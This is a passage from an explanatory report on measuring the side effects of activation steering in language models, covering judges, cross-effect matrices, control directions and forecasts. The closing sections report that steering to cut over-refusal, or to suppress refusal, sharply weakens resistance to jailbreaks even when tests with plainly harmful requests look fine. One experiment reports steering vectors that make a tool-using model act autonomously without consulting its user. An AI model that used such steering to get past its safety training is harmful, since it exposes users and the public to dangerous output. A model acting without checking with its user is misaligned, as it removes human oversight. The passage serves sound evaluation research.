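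| Terminology; evaluative language; emotional tone; personalisation; alternative options | Depends on the model and behaviour |

The rise in ambiguity and contradiction is the most general result. Formality and evidence fell more often than they rose, but someone steering a particular model could easily see them rise. Reasoning depth changed in opposite directions in Llama and Qwen.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to how many answers changed. Suppose steering makes 50 of 1,000 answers more ambiguous, makes 5 less ambiguous and leaves 945 unchanged. The result would be highly significant. The effect size that Adarsh and colleagues report would also be large, about 0.82 out of 1 if the changes are equally big, because this measure ignores pairs with no difference. They note that ambiguity, contradiction and metaphor changed less often than other qualities, so these effects are consistent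 but uncommon.

Reading individual pairs of answers helps explain the scores. The researchers asked Qwen whether it would say that only the total amount of happiness matters morally. With and without steering, it answered no and called the view a form of utilitarianism. The unsteered answer named Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill as supporters, while the steered answer named nobody, so the evidence score fell from 2 to 0. Both answers are fluent and relevant. In the whole experiment, no dimension had a correlation above 0.38 with perplexity.

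Other pairs are harder to interpret because the answer changed. When asked to speak only in riddles from now on, Gemma agreed playfully without steering and refused with it. In refusing, it called clear information helpful, which raised the score for evaluative language from 0 to 2. But refusals usually come with reasons, and the unedited model might have used the same language if it had refused, so the change in style may follow from the intended change in behaviour. An evaluator can test for this by analysing pairs with the same conclusion separately, or by prompting the unedited model to reach the steered model's conclusion and comparing the two texts.

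These shifts don't seem to come mainly from direct overlap between steering vectors and discourse dimensions. Adarsh and colleagues built a vector for each dimension they tried to correct and found that its cosine similarity with the behaviour vectors was close to zero in the middle layers, where they steered. In later layers the similarity moved away from zero, becoming positive or negative depending on the behaviour. Stronger steering generally produced larger shifts, although metaphor changed by about the same amount at every strength.

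### Correcting the shift with another vector

If steering has made answers less formal, an engineer can try adding a formality vector as well. Adarsh and colleagues built such correcting vectors with the usual difference of averages, from unsteered answers that scored 2 and 0 on a dimension. With v as the behaviour vector and d as the correcting vector, the full intervention is

h becomes h + αv ± k|α|d

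The plus sign restores a quality that steering removed, and the minus sign removes one that steering introduced. The correction grows with the steering strength α and is zero when α is zero. None of the three variants tested was clearly best: adding d at the same layer as v, adding it at a different layer, or first removing the part of d that points along v.

In one example, steering made Qwen agree to accept a disputed ten-dollar bill but removed its explanation. Adding a vector for reasoning depth brought back an explanation and kept the choice, but Qwen also wrote that in a real situation it would be better to involve the authorities or a mediator, which partly retracts the choice.

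They tested six dimensions on 11,833 cases in which steering had moved a score from 0 to 2 or from 2 to 0. The correction returned the score to its original value in 78% of cases, with large differences between dimensions:

| Dimension | Score restored |
|---|---|
| Evaluative language | 93% |
| Terminology | 86% |
| Formality | 83% |
| Reasoning depth | 80% |
| Contextualization | 79% |
| Repetition | 48% |

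Removing excess reasoning depth worked 96% of the time, but restoring lost depth worked only 63%. Repetition was probably hardest because too few unsteered answers were repetitive. Adarsh and colleagues therefore had to build the repetition vector from steered text, which mixed it with the behaviour vectors.

The 78% is a best case because it uses the most successful variant for each combination of model, dimension and direction, and because each answer had seven to nine chances, at increasing values of k, to reach the right score. In normal use, nobody would know in advance which answers needed correcting or by how much. The same judge both supplied the labels for building the vectors and decided whether they had worked, so some of the success may come from qualities that only this judge associates with formality or reasoning.

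Of the successful corrections, 92.8% kept the steered preference, meaning the model still scored the same one of the two options higher. The main exception was adding formality to Qwen, where 61% did. About 72% of cases (78% × 92.8%) had both the right discourse score and the steered preference.

Adarsh and colleagues also read 484 corrected answers and found defects in 26%. Repetition was the most common defect, affecting 16% of the answers, and 4% were nonsensical. If defects were equally common among all the successful corrections, only a little over half of the cases would meet all three criteria. Steering alone also causes repetition, so these figures would be more informative alongside a count of defects in the steered answers before correction.

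### The wrong amount and the wrong direction

A list of changed dimensions doesn't show how large the unwanted changes are compared with the intended one. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) present a way to measure this, built for user requests to rewrite a text, such as "make this harder to read and a little longer".

They treat each text as a point in what they call a goal-space, with one axis per quality. Their four axes are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Formulas compute each one without a judge, and the researchers rescale the results to run from 0 to 1. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), the longer version of the paper, gives the formulas. Reading difficulty, for example, is a school grade:

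0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A request has a starting point z₀, which is the source text, and a target z*. The rewritten text lands at some point z. The steering error is the distance from z to z*, and it splits into two parts:

- **Miscalibration** is the part of the error that lies along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested. It measures too much or too little of the right change.
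- **Orthogonality** is the part at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the distance the text actually moved. It measures how much of the movement was sideways, so a high value is bad.

Take a text with reading difficulty 0.3 and formality 0.4, and a request to raise difficulty by 0.4 and leave formality alone. The target is (0.7, 0.4). Here are three possible results:

| Result (difficulty, formality) | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
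|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0.31, 0.41) | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

In the top row, the text moved 0.3 along the difficulty axis and 0.4 along the formality axis, a total distance of 0.5. The change in difficulty fell 0.1 short of the requested 0.4, which gives a miscalibration of 0.25. Dividing the formality movement by the total distance gives an orthogonality of 0.80, so the shift in formality is a serious side effect. The text in the middle row has no side effect but overshoots the requested change, so a weaker push might fix it. The text in the bottom row hardly changed, yet its orthogonality is high because half of its movement was in formality. Orthogonality is a proportion, so evaluators should read it alongside the distance moved.

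Orthogonality also rises when the requested qualities change unevenly. If a user asks for 0.4 more difficulty and 0.4 more formality and gets only the difficulty, the text has moved at 45° to the requested direction. Orthogonality is then 0.71, even though no unrequested quality changed. In the main experiment by Chang and colleagues, every request involved three of the four qualities, so part of the orthogonality they found may come from uneven changes in the requested ones.

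That experiment used 64 source texts with 32 requests each and covered GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models from 2025 or earlier. Larger models were better at making the right amount of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to 0.455 in the version with 70 billion. Orthogonality hardly improved, and even the best model had a median of 0.718. Models asked to make a text harder to read tended to make it more formal as well. They did worse when a request went against this association, such as a request for harder but less formal text. Telling a model to change nothing else didn't solve the problem.

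An evaluator needs to measure both miscalibration and orthogonality, because a model can do well on one by failing on the other. Before further training, the smaller Llama model copied the source text unchanged in 13% of tests, which guarantees no unrequested changes. When Chang and colleagues trained it only to reduce orthogonality, average orthogonality fell from 0.147 to 0.025, but miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463. Training on the full steering error cut miscalibration to 0.294 and left orthogonality nearly unchanged at 0.160.

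An evaluator could apply the framework to activation steering by measuring how far steering moves the answer from the unedited model's answer. They would also have to decide how much change is right, because a steering strength, unlike a user's request, doesn't specify how much the text should change. The results for rewriting also show that a prompt can have side effects, so a fair comparison of steering with prompting measures them for both methods.

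### Judges, length and prompts

The number of differences a comparison finds depends on the judge. Pope and colleagues repeated their blind tests of the ROME edits with three models as judge. On average, 29.3 descriptions passed with one judge, 14.0 with another and 16.7 with the third. With all three judges, the ROME edits appeared to change their model less than a much larger round of training had changed another. A judge is therefore more reliable for ranking two edits by how much they changed a model than for giving an exact count of side effects.

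Length is a particular problem because edits often change it and judges may respond to it. In the experiment by Adarsh and colleagues, the correlation between word count and the judge's scores reached about 0.6 for some dimensions. An answer that seems to have lost reasoning depth may partly just be shorter. Judges also vary in how they treat length:

- In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs where they picked a winner, although it was on average only 13 or 14 words longer.
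- In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred padded answers, a Claude model preferred the shorter ones and GPT-4o was almost neutral.
- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports very little length bias in 21 judges on one benchmark, with a warning against generalising from it.

It is safest to test the judge that will do the scoring. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) suggests writing the same content at two lengths, so that any difference in score must come from the length. In the same paper, a statistical correction for length and format raised agreement with the reference labels from 0.58 to 0.86 and from 0.63 to 0.80 on two sets of pairs where the judge wrongly favoured longer answers. The correction relied on those labels, though, so an evaluator would need some human judgements first.

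Correcting for length can also hide real damage. If an edit shortens answers by cutting out the reasoning, the correction would also remove the effect of the lost reasoning from the scores. An evaluator should therefore report the change in length as a separate result and give the other scores with and without the correction.

A paired comparison also finds only the differences that its prompts bring out. Kempf and colleagues compared a Gemma model with a version trained to assume that its user is a woman. On 1,000 ordinary chat prompts, the comparison found shorter, less detailed answers but missed the assumption, because hardly any of the prompts were likely to elicit it. Detecting changes in behaviour requires prompts chosen for that purpose. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses such prompts to measure how steering one behaviour affects others across a set of 67.

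### Which differences matter

Testers still have to rank a long list of real differences by importance. Kempf and colleagues measure how often a difference appears and how reliably it identifies the right model, and they have three language models rate how interesting it is. These measures can conflict. In the model trained on risky financial advice, harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of pairs, but it came from the retrained model every time. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The new tables were far more common, but most users would care much more about the harmful advice.

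How much a difference matters also depends on what the text is for. More metaphors could be welcome in a story but confusing in instructions for taking medicine, and losing named sources matters more in a legal summary than in a chat. After the open question has produced a list of differences, the team can decide how much change in each it will accept, then score a fresh set of pairs against those limits.

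## Measuring behaviours that nobody meant to change

To find out whether an edit has changed behaviours such as social bias or willingness to ask questions, an evaluator has to list those behaviours in advance and write prompts that could elicit them. Anthropic ran an early test of this kind in 2024, and researchers have since tested dozens of behaviours at once.

### Anthropic's 29 features

Golden Gate Claude suggested that turning up a feature puts more of what its label describes into the model's output. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this with 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them with labels about social bias, politics or neutrality. The researchers steered the model with each feature and ran the same five tests each time: two knowledge tests, a benchmark covering nine kinds of social bias, and multiple-choice questions on abortion and on immigration.

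Knowledge scores stayed fairly stable for all 29 features at steering factors between −5 and 5, and fell sharply outside that range. Within it, some features changed answers that seemed unrelated to them. Raising the steering factor for "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Turning up the anti-abortion feature increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. The immigration feature changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%, so an engineer who chose a feature by its label would have picked the one with the weaker effect.

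Anthropic's explanation is that its labels describe the texts on which a feature is active, which doesn't guarantee that adding the feature will have a matching effect on what the model writes. A label also doesn't give the direction of the effect. Adding a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias may make the model less biased, more biased or just more likely to write about gender.

In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, it offered several versions, some with "he" and some with "she". With the "Gender bias awareness" feature set to 5, it wrote "she" and added that nursing is a mostly female profession. At 12, it ignored the sentence and wrote about women in elementary teaching.

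Later work separates the text a feature responds to from its effect on what the model writes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each feature two scores, both based on the tokens its direction most directly promotes. The input score is high if those tokens match the texts on which the feature is active, and the output score is high if they match what the model writes when steered with the feature. In Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant.

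Some unexpected effects were good. Steering with a feature for multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories without lowering accuracy on the bias benchmark. Instructions in a prompt can also cause unexpected effects. When Durmus and colleagues instructed the model to be generally in favour of abortion rights, it chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time, compared with 51% when they instructed it to be generally opposed.

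All five tests used multiple choice, which leaves no room for behaviours such as asking questions or giving examples.

 

### How the cross-effect matrix works

Ong, Sim and colleagues, in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026), measured such behaviours in free text. They listed 67, from giving examples to spotting harmful intent, and tested how steering each one affects the others. The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. They built one for each of three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, as follows:

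1. **Vectors.** They built a difference-of-averages vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts. A behaviour counted as steerable only if its vector reliably changed that behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 in the three models. The others stayed in the matrix as columns.
2. **Prompts.** They wrote six sets: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. Each prompt gives some behaviours a chance to appear without asking for them. "Book me a flight", for example, lets the model ask where to.
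3. **Strengths.** For each vector they found the widest range in which the text didn't break down. Perplexity could rise by at most 20%, and a separate check limited repetition.
4. **Answers.** They used 16 prompts from each set, five strengths across the range and four samples at each strength, which makes 20 answers per prompt.
5. **Scores.** An LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives 2 a probability of 0.6 and 3 a probability of 0.4, the score is 2.4.
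6. **Slopes.** For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as strength increased. The average slope over the 96 prompts is the matrix entry.

Here is one entry with invented numbers. A team steers towards short answers and measures how often the model gives examples. On one prompt, the average scores are:

| Strength α | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for giving examples | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

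The average strength is zero, so the slope is the sum of each strength times its score, divided by the sum of the squared strengths:

(−5.6 − 2.7 + 0 + 2.2 + 4.6) / (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = −0.15

Suppose the slopes for all 96 prompts average −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The range is 4 units wide, so steering across it lowers the score by 0.2 points. To test whether this could be chance, divide the average by its standard error:

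t = −0.05 / (0.14 / √96) ≈ −3.5

That is strong evidence of a real effect. If the slopes had varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.25, t would be about −2.0 and the entry would count as zero.

The significance threshold has to be strict because each Gemma matrix involves 3,432 tests. Even if steering had no side effects, about 170 of those tests would be significant at the usual 5% level. Ong and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

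### A third to a half of all pairs

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Size exceeded by the largest tenth | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

These sizes measure the change from the strongest steering away from a behaviour to the strongest steering towards it. Steering in only one direction, starting from an unsteered model, would produce roughly half that change.

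Some vectors have far more side effects than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9. Steering the model towards explaining its policies clearly produced the largest single side effect, a rise of 1.09 points in initiative.

One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. At one end the model elaborates, with more initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation, and at the other it is terse. Each vector has a number for how strongly it pushes the model towards elaboration, and each measured behaviour has a number for how strongly it responds. Multiplying the two gives the predicted side effect. For example, if a vector has 0.6 and giving examples has 1.2, the predicted side effect is 0.72 points.

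Longer answers explain only part of this pattern. Vectors that lengthened answers more also pushed harder towards elaboration, but the pattern remained after Ong and colleagues corrected the scores for length. The judge's habits don't fully explain it either, because the main pattern in scores for unsteered text accounted for only 9–10% of the variance.

A team could therefore catch many of the largest side effects by measuring a few behaviours, such as taking initiative and giving examples. It would miss many smaller ones, because about half of the significant effects come mostly from something other than this pattern.

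The evidence is stronger for which effects exist than for their exact size. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from separate halves of the prompts, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.73 to 0.86, and the 100 largest effects almost always kept their direction. A second judge, from the Qwen family, re-scored part of the Gemma-3-4B output, and its results had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's.

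The judge's scores matched a person's much less consistently. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours by correcting a language model's draft ratings, without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation reached the required 0.70 for only four behaviours. The two judges may therefore be scoring some behaviours by a shared standard that differs from people's.

### Controls with random directions

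The usual control for a steering vector is a random direction of the same length. Ong and colleagues report that random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. That is a tiny fraction of the median side effect, but they tested the control on only six matrix entries and with one random seed.

Matching the vectors' length may also be too easy a test. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) point out in *SteerCheck* that two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. They recommend matching the disturbance itself, measured by how much the next-token probabilities change on unrelated prompts.

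In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared steering vectors with three kinds of control direction in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each of the 109 combinations of vector, layer and strength was compared with 20 control directions of each kind. The steering vectors raised the probability of the target answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the average change for each kind of control was close to zero.

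| Control | Combinations where steering beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|
| Random direction of the same length | 105 of 109 |
| Random direction causing the same disturbance | 92 of 109 |
| Vector built from shuffled labels | 79 of 109 |

Raj shuffled the labels by swapping the two answers in each contrasting pair with a probability of one half, then built the vector as usual. Luo and colleagues warn that the resulting vector can keep much of the original direction. Suppose every pair has the same difference, d. After shuffling, some pairs contribute d and others −d, so the average is a short vector along d or −d. Scaling it back to full length gives the original steering vector or its opposite. The effects average zero over many shuffles, but a single shuffle can have an effect as large as the real one. This probably explains some of the 30 combinations in which steering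 failed to stand out.

Raj's controls test the intended effect. An evaluator could test side effects the same way by measuring how the control directions change every column of the matrix. If the control directions reduce formality as much as the politeness vector does, the loss of formality comes from disturbing the model, not from politeness.

### Why similar vectors can have different effects

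Running a whole matrix of tests takes a lot of compute. Comparing the vectors takes less, but it only hints at side effects. For example, if the politeness vector has a low cosine similarity to the vagueness vector, adding politeness might not make answers vaguer.

The cosine similarity between two steering vectors can't correctly predict side effects for every pair of behaviours. It is the same whichever vector comes first, so it gives one prediction for both side effects, but the two can have opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. One possible reason is that a thorough answer has room for caveats, whereas a model may end its answer after disclosing uncertainty.

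Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs. Most of these held up in further tests, including all 39 in Gemma-3-4B and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

Most pairs agree in sign, but cosine similarity still predicts the effects poorly. Ong and colleagues predicted the effects for each behaviour from cosine similarity, using a line fitted to the other behaviours. These predictions explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but the best version differed between models, and choosing it required measuring the matrix first.

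Cosine similarity also ignores how easily each behaviour changes. Which behaviour is measured accounts on its own for 34–49% of the variation in the size of side effects, regardless of the vector. Cosine similarity also compares vectors at the layer where they are added, before later layers process them nonlinearly.

Raj found much the same with seven behaviours and 1,176 measurements. Cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the side effects when Raj included the signs of both, but only 0.04 when Raj compared their sizes. It is therefore a weak predictor of a side effect's direction and almost useless for predicting its size.

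Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, provides a striking case. Yap steered a Qwen model that could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. The vectors for five traits were nearly at right angles, with cosines of at most 0.086, but all of them made the model more autonomous. The effects below are in standard deviations:

| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Effect on autonomy |
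|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Eagerness to use tools | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 |
| Risk-taking | 0.40 | 1.29 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 |

The autonomy measure exaggerates this. A run counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything, so a model that stops using tools altogether gets the maximum score. Deference is the same measure reversed. Most of the vectors act at different layers, which makes the cosine similarities between them hard to interpret. But the tool-use and risk vectors act at the same layer, and both raised autonomy even though their cosine similarity was −0.065.

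### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues developed a forecast that allows for opposite effects. It needs no steered text, only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model with the judge's scores for them. From these they learn two things:

- a matrix W that predicts a token's activation a few layers later from its activation at the steering layer
- a probe r for each behaviour, which is a direction that predicts the judge's score from the later activation

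The forecast for steering behaviour i and measuring behaviour j is

(W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Here W maps the steering vector to the later layer, where the probe measures its effect. The vector that produces a behaviour can differ from the probe that detects it, so the predicted effect of steering one behaviour on another can differ from the predicted effect in reverse.

Take an invented example with activations two numbers long, and suppose W leaves them unchanged:

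| Behaviour | Steering vector v | Probe r |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Each steering vector increases the behaviour it targets by 1. Steering towards thoroughness also makes the model disclose more uncertainty, since (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1. Steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes the model less thorough, since (0, 1) · (1, −1) = −1. Someone who checked only the cosine between the two steering vectors, which is zero, would expect no side effect either way.

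Ong and colleagues tested the forecast on behaviours whose side effects they had not used to build it. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

The forecast's advantage over cosine similarity is less clear. Among the tenth of side effects that cosine similarity ranked highest, it predicted the direction correctly 66–75% of the time, and the difference between the methods could be chance. The forecast was better at ranking all the side effects of a new vector, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. It also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

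The forecast misses most of the large effects. The tenth it flagged contained only 18–23% of the largest tenth of effects. Listing the behaviours that usually change most worked better, although that requires an existing matrix. These results also leave out 21 to 30 of the 67 behaviours, because the probes couldn't recognise them reliably enough. A team can use the forecast to decide what to test first, but it would be unsafe to skip a test because the forecast is low.

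Similar forecasts exist for features from sparse autoencoders. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, took 300 features in each of four models and predicted how many other features in a later layer each would disturb when steered. The predictions used statistics available before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to others, and had a rank correlation of between 0.38 and 0.63 with the measured counts.

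In GPT-2, the most useful statistic was crowding among directions, but in Llama-3.1-8B it was how strongly the feature directly changes the scores of output tokens. When Duan used the forecasts to choose features, those chosen in Llama disturbed fewer other features for the same effect, while those chosen in Pythia only had more consistent effects. A forecasting rule that works for one model therefore needs to be checked on others. Duan measured changes inside the model, some of which may not affect the text.

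### What a smaller test could keep

A full matrix requires about 128,000 answers per model (67 behaviours × 96 prompts × 20 answers), and the judge rates each answer 67 times. Based on the running times Ong and colleagues report, this takes roughly 180 to 210 GPU-hours.

Most teams have one vector to test and need only one row, which takes 1,920 answers, or about three GPU-hours at the same rate. If the strength is already fixed, they can compare four unsteered answers with four steered ones for each prompt, for a total of 768. Using 20 answers per prompt, spread over five strengths, would reduce sampling noise only slightly, but it would also show where side effects begin.

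Cutting prompts weakens the test more. With 24 prompts instead of 96, the standard error doubles, and the smallest change the test can detect rises from about 0.11 points to 0.22. The test would then miss around half of the side effects that Ong and colleagues found. Using fewer prompt sets would also give some behaviours no chance to appear.

Judging the answers takes at least as much computing time as writing them, so measuring fewer behaviours saves a good deal of time. A reasonable short list has the behaviours that matter most to users, two or three that track how elaborate the answers are, and any that are forecast to change. Yap's five-trait experiment, with 50 scenarios and 1,800 runs, cost about $250, including training the sparse autoencoders.

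A small matrix can also give a single figure for comparing methods. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for five personality traits by dividing the average change in the other four traits, ignoring signs, by the change in the target trait. If the target rises by 1 point and the others change by 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, the figure is 0.2. This figure doesn't show which traits changed, so the matrix is still needed when one trait matters more than the rest.

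Behaviours that aren't on the short list can still change. Raj chose steering strengths so that scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks fell by no more than 3 percentage points, then tested the same settings on math word problems, where accuracy fell by 10 points on average. The test had only 64 problems, so the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 settings, but a team that tested only the three benchmarks would have missed it.

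## Checking safety behaviour and unfamiliar inputs

Everyday test prompts can't show whether an edited model still refuses dangerous requests. Plainly harmful requests may not be enough either, because people who want a harmful answer often disguise their request with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past a model's safety training. An edited model can refuse nearly every plainly harmful request while answering many more of the disguised ones.

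Every edit needs these tests, because even steering towards a harmless topic or style can weaken refusal. The happiness vector, for example, made a model comply with harmful requests.

### Three levels of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three levels. Their main example is over-refusal, in which a safety-trained model rejects harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. An engineer who steers a model to reduce over-refusal has to check each level:

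- **General specificity:** unrelated abilities stay the same. The model still writes fluently and does as well on tests of knowledge and mathematics.
- **Control specificity:** closely related behaviour stays the same. The model still refuses requests that really are harmful.
- **Robust specificity:** the related behaviour also stays the same when the inputs change. The model still refuses harmful requests that come with a jailbreak.

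Goyal and Daumé looked at what 12 earlier papers on steering had tested. Eight covered general specificity, two covered control specificity at least in part, and none covered robust specificity. Some had tested whether steering still produced the target behaviour on new kinds of input, but robust specificity concerns behaviour that the edit was supposed to leave unchanged.

### An experiment on over-refusal

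Goyal and Daumé steered four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 8 billion weights. They compared five methods:

- a difference of averages
- the direction of a linear classifier
- a vector trained to make good example answers more likely
- ReFT-r1, which combines the classifier and the trained vector
- partial orthogonalisation, which finds a direction for needless refusals, takes out part of its overlap with the direction for justified ones, and removes what is left from the activations

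Each method learned from 256 examples, which in the main experiment included harmful requests paired with refusals as a safety constraint. For methods with an adjustable strength, Goyal and Daumé chose the strength that gave the widest gap between how often the model answered harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones.

They tested over-refusal on two sets of harmless requests, PHTest, which also supplied training examples, and the harder ORBench. To test robust specificity, they put 25 jailbreak prompts in front of 100 harmful requests, which made 2,500 combinations. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, scored the safety of the answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with changes in percentage points:

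| Method | PHTest requests answered | ORBench requests answered | MMLU | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84% | 43% | 55% | 97% | 55% |
| Difference of averages | +8 | +15 | −7 | −4 | −28 |
| Linear classifier | +10 | +32 | 0 | −10 | −30 |
| Trained vector | +4 | −21 | −8 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | +5 | +3 | −3 | −23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +9 | +57 | −1 | −3 | −25 |

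After partial orthogonalisation, the model answered all the ORBench requests, kept its knowledge and was almost as safe as before on plain harmful requests. But with jailbreaks, its safety score fell from 55% to 30%.

The other models followed the same pattern. Across all 20 combinations of model and method, general ability fell significantly in only one, and safety on plain harmful requests fell significantly in four. Safety with jailbreaks fell in all 20, by 5 to 30 points. Three of the four models were already vulnerable to jailbreaks before editing, scoring only 55% to 60%.

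The smallest fall, 5 points, is probably misleading. It came from the trained vector in Qwen, the only combination that significantly reduced general ability. MMLU accuracy there dropped by 29 points, and the perplexity of the model's answers rose from about 4 to 16. Broken text is rarely harmful, so a safety classifier may give it a good score. But it would also raise the count of requests answered, because that count includes any reply without a typical refusal phrase.

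### Why plain harmful requests can miss the damage

To explain the result, Goyal and Daumé plotted activations from one layer of the Qwen model along their two main axes of variation. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than harmful requests without one did.

Suppose a model refuses any request whose activation scores above 1 along a certain direction, and steering lowers every score by 0.6.

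| Request | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.2 | −0.4 | Answered both times |
| Harmless but dangerous-looking | 1.4 | 0.8 | Now answered, as intended |
| Harmful, plainly worded | 4.0 | 3.4 | Still refused |
| Harmful, with a jailbreak | 1.3 | 0.7 | Now answered |

The plain request starts so far above the threshold that it stays above it after the edit, so testing only such requests would not reveal the problem. A weaker push wouldn't help, because any push large enough to bring 1.4 below the threshold also brings 1.3 below it.

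Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and a two-dimensional plot can make groups appear to overlap when they are separate along some other axis. A method that used such an axis might avoid the problem, but none of the five methods did.

The weakness also appears outside jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé steered the same models to answer from a supplied document when it contradicts what they learned in training. For example, a document might state that Duke won the 1994 US college basketball championship, which Arkansas actually won. Steering raised the share of answers that followed the document by 8 to 27 points. With no document, accuracy changed little, by between −7 and +5 points.

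In the next test, the models received a document on the right topic that didn't answer the question, such as one about the 1996 championship. Accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points in every combination. In three of the four models, it ended at 8% or lower, after starting between 14% and 25%. This is a serious failure for anyone steering a model that answers from search results, because searches often return related documents that don't contain the answer.

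### Shifts across nine areas of safety

Refusal is only one of the behaviours that matter for safety. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measures nine areas with 18 datasets. It steers a model in one area and measures the effects on all the others. The main experiments cover Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and five steering methods that differ in how they find and apply a direction.

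They steered to reduce two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a supplied text and inventing facts) and two kinds of social bias. They also suppressed refusal, to see how easily an attacker could do so and what else would change.

Their measure of side effects, called entanglement, is the square root of the average squared change across the areas that nobody steered. Squaring gives large changes more weight. The table shows average entanglement in percentage points:

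| Area measured | Refusal suppressed | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours, such as flattery | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

A dash marks the area they were steering.

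Reasoning hardly changed, whichever area they steered. A team that checked only reasoning and knowledge scores would have judged all these edits safe.

The largest individual shifts were far bigger than these averages. Social behaviours worsened by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political opinions as far as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Some side effects were improvements, but the harmful ones were larger and made up 84% of the total squared change.

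Side effects also depended on the method. Two methods made Llama invent fewer facts, but one made it contradict supplied texts less often and the other more often. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama towards better moral judgement, two of the methods increased both kinds of bias.

The figures for social behaviours are less certain than the rest. GPT-4o judged the responses to about 110 prompts per behaviour, and Siu and colleagues advise reading the results as trends. The political figures are based on the probabilities of the answer options, because Llama failed to give a valid answer about two-thirds of the time. The largest averages come from suppressing refusal, which few engineers would do deliberately.

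### Changed instructions at a fixed strength

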